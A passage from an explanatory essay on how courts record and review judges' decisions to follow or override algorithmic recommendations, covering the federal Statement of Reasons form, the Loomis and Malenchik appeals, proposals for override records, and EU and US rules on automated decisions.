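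Better reasoning doesn't guarantee more consistent sentences either. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests in which an AI decision model called Jev answered all nine trick questions correctly in each of 500 attempts. When Jev chose a sentence between 3 and 9 months, however, its choice changed with the total of two dice, generally rising as the total increased from 5 upward. Irrelevant numbers influence experienced lawyers in the same way. But a court can run the same case file through a model thousands of times, changing only the dice, and measure the effect before it sentences any defendant.

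## What a record of an override should contain

A court has to learn from what judges write down, because it can't give a judge the same case file thousands of times, as it can an AI model. US federal judges must complete a standard form, the Statement of Reasons, in every case involving a felony or one of the more serious misdemeanours.

### The federal Statement of Reasons

On the current form, U.S. Courts' *Statement of Reasons* (2025), the judge first states whether she accepts the presentence report, whether a mandatory minimum applies and whether there was a plea agreement. She then enters the guideline range and marks whether the sentence falls within, below or above it.

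A judge who leaves the range must also record what the prosecution wanted and give her reasons. She can tick any of about fifty boxes, such as "Military Service", "Early Plea Agreement" and "Policy Disagreement with the Guidelines". Most of the boxes have no line for details, and one covers both remorse and lack of remorse.

A judge who stays within the range usually doesn't have to explain her sentence on the form. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025), she must state why she chose a particular point in the range only if the range spans more than 24 months. For the bank robber's range of 57–71 months, she would only tick a box.

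The public can't see the form. It was part of the public court file until 2001, but prisoners were pressing one another for copies to find out who had informed for the government, and they threatened or assaulted some who refused. A memorandum attached to *Order Designating the Probation Office as the Official Keeper* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2001) explains that the federal courts removed the form from the public file for this reason. The new policy limited copies mainly to the lawyers on both sides, probation officers, the Sentencing Commission and the prison service.

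Courts must send the form to the Commission within 30 days of the judgment. Kitchens (2025), in *Commission Collection of Individual Sentencing Data*, describes how Commission staff process it. If the form, the judgment or the presentence report is missing, staff send the case back. Otherwise they compare the sentence with the range and enter the reasons for any sentence outside it. Some judges write only "plea agreement" or refer to a transcript, so staff search that document for the reason. Sometimes the form and the judgment contradict each other about whether the sentence is within the range. If staff can't resolve the conflict, they code the sentence as outside the range with no reason.

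### What the boxes leave out

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, judges gave 99,724 reasons for 17,687 downward variances in fiscal year 2025, an average of 5.6 each. A judge who ticks six boxes doesn't reveal which reason mattered most, or whether she would have left the guideline range without it.

Many of the reasons are also vague. The most common one, which judges gave 11,973 times, was "the history and characteristics of the defendant", a phrase from the statute that could cover almost anything about a person. Another box combines the seriousness of the offence, respect for the law and just punishment. It was the most common reason for going above the range and the second most common for going below it.

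Some records are incomplete. In 1,014 of the downward variances, the documents did not contain enough information for staff to determine all the reasons. In 1,872 of the 20,577 variances in either direction, the Commission had no information on who had sought the sentence. This affects the statistics, because the Commission includes 1,392 of those cases in the 11,349 variances it counts as lacking prosecutors' backing. The form that courts introduced in November 2025 may help, since it has separate boxes for whether prosecutors sought, accepted or opposed a sentence below the range.

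Even a complete form contains only the reasons that a judge is aware of and willing to give. The bail judges who detained more people after hearing an unrelated violent case would probably not have listed that case as a reason. Researchers discovered the effect by comparing many decisions.

### Three purposes of a record

A record of reasons can make the decision-maker think, help the affected person appeal, and show the people who wrote a rule where it fails. A form that serves one of these purposes well may serve the others badly.

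A record can make a judge think only if it is completed before the decision. Federal judges can sign the Statement of Reasons after the hearing, as happened in Kaylon Pruitt's case. Pruitt, who was 22, had come to the door with a shotgun because he thought a parole officer was an intruder. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction, and his guideline range was 37–46 months. His lawyer asked for a sentence at the bottom of the range because of his upbringing and mental health, while prosecutors called him dangerous and asked for the top. On May 21, 2014, the judge gave him 46 months without explaining why. The Statement of Reasons followed eight days later, with a tick beside "the court finds no reason to depart".

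A defendant who wants to appeal needs reasons promptly and in words he can understand. John Gleeson, who had defended the binding guidelines in 2003, wrote the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Pruitt* (Gleeson, 2016). He said that the sentencing judge should have explained the sentence in open court. Pruitt might then not have appealed, and an appeal would have been easier to decide. The court still upheld the 46-month sentence because Pruitt's side had not objected at the hearing and the facts in the presentence report supported it.

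Tick boxes suit the people who write a rule, who need reasons they can count across thousands of cases. The boxes are less useful to a defendant, who learns little from a tick beside "history and characteristics".

### What the child pornography cases can prove

Child pornography cases show how much the U.S. Sentencing Commission can learn by counting variances. In 2025, 818 of the 1,432 sentences in these cases (57.1 per cent) were variances, compared with 31.2 per cent for all crimes. The Commission could measure the size of 790 of these variances. Judges went below the guideline range in 744 of those, by an average of 47 months, and above it in 46.

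The lopsided pattern suggests that most judges who left the range thought it too harsh. If the range were about right and judges just disagreed with one another, they should have gone above it roughly as often as below. The pattern doesn't prove that the judges were right, since Congress could reply that they underestimate the harm to children. Prosecutors also sought more than a third of downward variances across all crimes, so some of the 744 may reflect their view as well.

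A high variance rate also doesn't show what is wrong with a rule. Tax cases had a slightly higher rate than child pornography cases, 57.9 per cent, but the two guidelines may not have the same flaw. To show that a rule is bad, critics also need to explain how it goes wrong. The Commission did this for the child pornography guideline in a 2012 report to Congress. The guideline adds levels for features such as using a computer, which were meant to identify the more serious offenders but had come to apply to most offenders. Such an addition lengthens nearly every sentence without separating worse cases from milder ones. Anyone can check this by counting how often the addition applies, without relying on judges' opinions of the range.

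Better records could link the variances to the flaw. If 600 of the 818 forms named the computer addition, the Commission would know which line of the guideline to change first. But judges gave 33 reasons at least 480 times each for downward variances of all kinds, and disagreement with the guidelines is not among them. Either few judges gave that reason, or the Commission coded it under a broader heading.

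The Commission has not yet fixed the guideline. Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026) lists the subjects of the seven amendments of April 2026, and this guideline isn't among them. The Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) announces a general evaluation of the guidelines but doesn't mention this one.

Congress is part of the obstacle because it has given the Commission instructions about this guideline. The SAFE Act, a bill introduced in December 2025, would order a revision. According to a summary by congress.wiki, it would repeal several of those instructions and let the Commission depart from others, but would forbid it to lower the starting offence level. The Commission could then remove outdated additions, though sentences might not become much shorter.

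The House passed a version of the bill in January 2026, according to CongressDocket. In February, Senator Dick Durbin's office (2026) announced that a Senate committee had approved a package containing the bill. In late August, Rossmann (2026) reported in *Biggs Urges Senators Kelly and Gallego to Back Bipartisan Bill Combatting Child* that a House child-exploitation bill, apparently the same one, was still pending in the Senate.

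### Why agreeing is the cheaper choice

Gleeson objected that the form created a "path of least resistance". Judges had to give reasons for any sentence outside the range, but for a sentence within it only if the range was wider than 24 months. In fiscal year 2014, 82.3 per cent of defendants had ranges no wider than that. Yet federal law requires judges to state reasons for every sentence, and they may not assume that the range is right. Gleeson urged the courts and the Commission to change the form, but the 2025 version still has the 24-month rule. Minnesota and Virginia also require written reasons only for departures.

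Suppose the guideline range is 57–71 months and the judge thinks 54 is right. She can give 57 and tick one box, or give 54 and explain why. She may decide that a three-month difference isn't worth the trouble of an explanation, though she would probably write one if she thought 30 was right. If she gives 57, the requirement to explain has raised the adherence rate without changing her opinion, and the Commission never learns that she disagreed.

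There is a case for treating departures differently. A commission has already given its reasons for the range, so a judge who follows it can rely on them, and a small obstacle to departing may keep sentences closer together. But those reasons cover the range as a whole, so they don't explain why Pruitt got 46 months and not 37.

A better rule would base the duty to explain on how the decision affects the person. A bail court could require a written reason for every detention, even one the algorithm recommended. Detaining someone would then take the same work whether the judge followed the algorithm or overrode it, and releasing him would take less, much as it does when release is the default.

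### Whether giving reasons improves decisions

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on whether people decide better when they expect to justify their decisions. They found that people thought more self-critically if they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose view they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. People who knew the audience's view tended to move towards it, and people who had already committed themselves tended to defend their choice.

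The Statement of Reasons meets few of these conditions. Judges can complete it after deciding, and they know from the guideline range what the Commission recommends. It therefore seems more likely to increase adherence to the guidelines, or to lead judges to defend decisions they have already made, than to improve their decisions.

When people use automated advice, holding them accountable for accuracy works better. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people doing a simulated flight task relied less blindly on a computer aid if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The aid's advice came without supporting arguments, which a language model can generate, and participants did not have to write down their reasons each time they disagreed with it.

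An agency could test its form on old cases with known errors by randomly assigning staff to give no reasons, reasons only for overrides, or reasons for every decision. If requiring reasons for overrides increased acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally, the form would be raising adherence without improving judgment.

### A model record

The record should preserve the recommendation exactly as the person saw it, and the data behind it. Researchers could study Allegheny's faulty scores only because they could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones. The record should also include the tool's name and version. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which one tool rated a man a high risk for another sex offence and a second rated him average.

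The record should also contain the person's own view, which she enters before she sees the recommendation. Without it, nobody can distinguish the tool's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway, which was common in Dane County. Recording a first view may do little to keep the tool from swaying the final one, but it would show how often people changed their minds and, where outcomes are known, whether the change helped.

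If the person overrides the algorithm because of a fact it lacked, she should name the fact and say how she knows it. Such facts helped some bail judges and misled others. With the facts on record, a court could check which ones predict behaviour and add those to the algorithm.

She should then choose one main reason from a short list, to avoid the problem in the federal system, where a judge can tick six reasons without ranking them. The options could be a missing fact, a wrong input, an aim outside the algorithm's task, or disagreement with the rule. With such a list, Virginia's judges could have recorded their leniency towards young offenders as an aim outside the algorithm's task, and researchers would not have had to infer it.

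Somebody must add the outcome months later. Here is an invented record from a bail court:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation shown | Detain; risk of new arrest 6 out of 6; tool version 3.2 |
| Judge's view before seeing it | Release under supervision |
| Fact the algorithm lacked | Started residential drug treatment on March 1; the clinic confirmed this by telephone |
| Main reason | Missing fact |
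| Who asked | Defence; the prosecutor objected |
| Decision | Release to the clinic, with weekly reports |
| Outcome | Attended every hearing; no new arrest before the case ended on August 20 |

This outcome doesn't prove that the override was right, because many people with high scores behave well. But if 200 people whom judges released because of treatment misbehaved less often than other released people with the same score, the court would have evidence that treatment helps or that judges were choosing the right people for it. The full record should go to the defendant and his lawyer, but the public version should leave out medical details and any cooperation with prosecutors.

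The court also needs reasons for some agreements, since otherwise it can't learn why people accepted bad advice. A random sample would be enough. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, 1,000 of them overrides, and a full explanation takes six minutes. Explaining every override takes 100 hours, and explaining one in twenty of the 9,000 agreements takes another 45. Entering a first view in every case, at half a minute each, takes 83 hours. The total is 228 hours, or about 80 seconds per decision, compared with more than 1,000 hours if staff explained every decision.

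Sampling at that rate would still leave agreeing much quicker than overriding, with an average of 18 seconds of explanation compared with six minutes. The office could narrow the gap by accepting one line for most overrides and requiring the full explanation only for a random sample of them and for any decision that the affected person might want to appeal.

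## Who answers for a decision that an algorithm helped to make

A record of why a judge followed a recommendation protects a defendant only if someone who can change the sentence examines that record. In three American appeals over risk scores at sentencing, higher courts allowed the scores because a judge had made the final decision in each case, but they did little to find out how much the scores had influenced the judge.

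### Malenchik, Loomis and Brooks

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. Probation staff had rated him high-risk on a standard questionnaire, and a second test suggested he was dependent on alcohol or drugs. The trial judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence. The justices held that scores may help a judge decide how someone should serve a sentence, for example on probation with treatment, but may not be a reason to lengthen it. They trusted trial judges to use "sound discernment and discretion" in giving the scores proper weight.

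The justices admitted in a footnote that they didn't know which use this judge had made of the scores. The judge said that "all of this" depended on Malenchik's character and his risk of reoffending, which was "quite high", and then named the two tests, but the transcript doesn't show where his spoken sentence ended. He may have meant that the tests showed a high risk, which would make the scores part of his reason for the punishment, or that they showed what help Malenchik needed. The justices still concluded that he had not used the scores to lengthen the punishment, because he had also stressed Malenchik's criminal history, dishonesty and refusal to change.

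The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

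Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company treated the score's weights as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could check the 21 answers listed in the report and offer other evidence that the score was wrong. They allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score as long as it is not the deciding factor and other reasons independently support the sentence. They also required presentence reports to carry written cautions, including one that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

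After Loomis challenged his sentence, the judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without his COMPAS score. The justices accepted this, though people often can't tell how much a recommendation has influenced them. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the same facts can support many sentences. Suppose a defendant's crime and record could justify anything from three to seven years. A judge would have given four years without the score but gives six after seeing it. The crime and record can justify six years on their own, so the sentence meets the requirement even though the score added two years.

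The Court of Appeals of Virginia asked even less in *Christopher Drew Brooks v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2004). The guidelines recommended 7–16 months for statutory rape, and the state's risk score for sex offenders raised the top of the range to 24. The trial judge imposed a ten-year sentence and suspended all but 18 months. The appeal court upheld it because the guidelines were not binding and the sentence was within the statutory limits. Without the score, 18 months would have exceeded the range, and the judge would have had to explain the departure in writing.

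Three weeks later, in *Brian David Luttrell v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2004), a defendant argued before the Court of Appeals of Virginia that the same tool was an unreliable predictor. The court held that he couldn't raise this on appeal, because state law bars appeals over how judges apply the guidelines. It again relied on the judge's freedom to ignore the guidelines. But Luttrell's plea agreement required a sentence within the guideline range, so in his case the range was less optional than the court's reasoning implied.

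### Considering a score without relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately in *Loomis* to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to apply because the majority barred judges from using scores to determine whether someone goes to prison, but allowed them to use scores to divert low-risk people from prison. If two men differ only in their scores and the judge diverts only the one with the lower score, the score has determined which man goes to prison.

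Green considers the court's position contradictory, since a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any decision. This slightly overstates the problem, because a score can be one reason among several without being decisive. But the court could tell whether a score had been decisive only by asking the judge.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would show whether a judge understood the score, but not how much it affected the sentence. To show that, the judge would have to record a provisional sentence before seeing the score. Abrahamson also noted that the justices, after refusing a brief from the maker of COMPAS, had asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers.

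*Artificial Administration in Action* offers a more favourable reading, in which the court preserved the judge's moral judgment and let the tool inform it. The article concedes that the compromise may not last, because people tend to defer to automated advice.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can get round this by having someone approve every result. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means people must understand the tool, be able to override it and weigh other information. Green argues that these conditions are either hard to meet or don't help much. For example, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it.

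One objection to having staff check an algorithm is that agencies often adopt it because it predicts better than those same staff. The objection is strongest where the staff know nothing that the algorithm doesn't. It is weaker in places like Allegheny County, where call workers had heard the call and could open the original records.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies shift blame to front-line staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the system and could not withdraw it.

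Green therefore proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it, first by showing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision. In mixed cases, the agency would have to show by experiment that people decide better with the tool, testing it first with members of the public and then with its own staff. Elected representatives or the public would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

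Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool. But public review doesn't guarantee a good result. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission responded to years of criticism by removing so much from its risk tool that judges ignored it. Green could reply that the state should have dropped the tool, and his proposal would at least have required evidence that the tool helped judges.

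### The case for a human who must give reasons

Green's evidence mostly concerns whether people make decisions more accurate, but a stronger argument for making a human responsible for the decision doesn't depend on accuracy. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer whose article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), argues that a court's authority to bind people depends on a human judge writing reasons for each case and being able to defend them. A statistical system can't supply such reasons, because its output reflects patterns across many cases.

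A defendant can ask a judge why his drug treatment didn't change his sentence, and a higher court can review whether her answer is good enough. If a score alone determines the sentence, nobody owes him an answer. This is a good reason to keep a judge even if software predicts better than she does.

But the argument only justifies having a judge. An agency that wants to give her COMPAS would still have to show that the tool improves her decisions. The argument also assumes that the judge's stated reasons are the real ones, which the court in *Loomis* could not check. Green and De Oliveira disagree less than they first appear to, since Green would also leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people.

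### How fear of blame changes decisions

Making people answer for a decision also changes how they make it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested whether bail judges use an algorithm better when they face re-election. They compared 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who were not, using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019. The algorithm recommended detention for a fifth of defendants, and over the whole period the judges released two-thirds of that group anyway.

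Just before the election, the judges who faced voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions brought no clear gain in safety.

The study is too small to rule out a modest gain. The 17 judges handled 9,513 cases in 33 months, including roughly 170 recommendations to detain per quarter. Still, the timing suggests that the judges were responding to the election rather than to new information about risk. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they can't see that a detained one would have behaved well.

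Fear of blame can also lead to leniency if the algorithm recommends it, as may have happened in Kentucky. Albright cites research on US immigration detention, where release rates halved after officials removed recommendations to release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

If a court publishes only the crimes that defendants commit after release, it adds to the pressure on judges to detain. It could also publish how many people each judge detained against the algorithm's advice, so that voters can see some of the harm caused by caution.

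### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. A separate directive applies similar limits to police and criminal justice authorities.

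In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole created by the word "solely". A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. On that view the applicant could get an explanation from neither, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

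The judgment set no percentage for how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Polish clerks accepted the profiles 99.4 per cent of the time in the first six months, so by that standard the profiles might count as automated decisions, although a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the algorithm decided the outcome.

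The EU's AI Act assigns duties more directly. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. The institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The system must log events automatically, and the institution must keep the logs for at least six months.

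These duties don't fully answer Green's objection. The Act requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes. The logs need not contain a judge's reasons. A sentencing table falls outside the Act's definition of AI if people wrote all its rules, even though it may influence a judge as much as an AI system does.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for AI used in areas such as the courts, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

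The United States has no equivalent national law, but California has a narrower rule for bail. Section 1320.35 of its Penal Code requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years and to publish how each tool weighs its facts. Loomis wanted this kind of information about COMPAS but never got it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the California law as an example of detailed state law on whether tools treat groups fairly.

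### Dividing the responsibility

Four parties shape a decision like the one in *Loomis*, and each should answer for what it controls.

| Party | Answers for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rule | The tool's aim, the facts it counts and the cutoffs | Treating youth only as a risk when the law also treats it as a reason for leniency |
| Supplier | Whether the software works as specified and as accurately as promised | A query that returns zero for a parent with a long record |
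| Institution | Whether to use the tool, for what, and with how much staff time and testing | Giving clerks a tool and no time to question it |
| Decider | Whether to follow it in this case, and why | Ignoring a clear error in a file she has read |

More than one party can be responsible for the same failure. If a faulty query hides a parent's record, the supplier answers for the fault and the agency for failing to test the software. The call worker is to blame only if she saw the record, or should have checked it, and followed the score anyway.

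In Loomis's case, a private company wrote the rule, supplied the software and kept the weights secret. Wisconsin's corrections department chose the software, COMPAS, in 2012, though it was not designed for sentencing. Only the judge, not the company or the department, had to justify the sentence to Loomis, yet he knew much less than the company about how the score worked.

This arrangement is common because, as Nguyen and colleagues report, private companies supply most of the risk tools that state governments use. In a 2021 federal case, the owners of COMPAS let an expert examine it only under strict confidentiality limits. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal that courts should let defendants see such information under orders that forbid them to share it. That would protect the company's commercial interests while giving a defence lawyer information to test.

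A sentencing commission is a better model for the author of the rule. It is a public body that publishes its guidelines, so a defendant can recalculate his sentencing range. It also learns how the rule works in practice. The Code of Virginia (2023) requires court clerks to send the state's commission the worksheet for each felony sentence and any written explanation for departing from the guidelines. The commission can then revise the rule for every court at once.

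Elected politicians can also overrule a commission in public. Amendments to the federal guidelines take effect unless Congress rejects them, as it did in 1995 when the Commission tried to give crack and powder cocaine the same penalties. Anyone who thinks the 100-to-1 ratio between the two drugs was unjust can see that the Commission proposed ending it and Congress kept it.

Commissions can fail too. In 2012 the federal Commission reported flaws in its child pornography guideline, and it still hasn't fixed them. Virginia's commission published its sex offender risk score, but Luttrell could not get an appeals court to consider whether the score was reliable. A federal defendant is better protected in one respect, since he can usually win a new sentence if the judge started from a wrongly calculated range.

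A commission that bought AI software could keep the author's role only if its contract let it inspect and correct the model, test it on local cases and publish how it works. Defendants would also need the right, which Luttrell lacked, to argue on appeal that the tool itself is unreliable.
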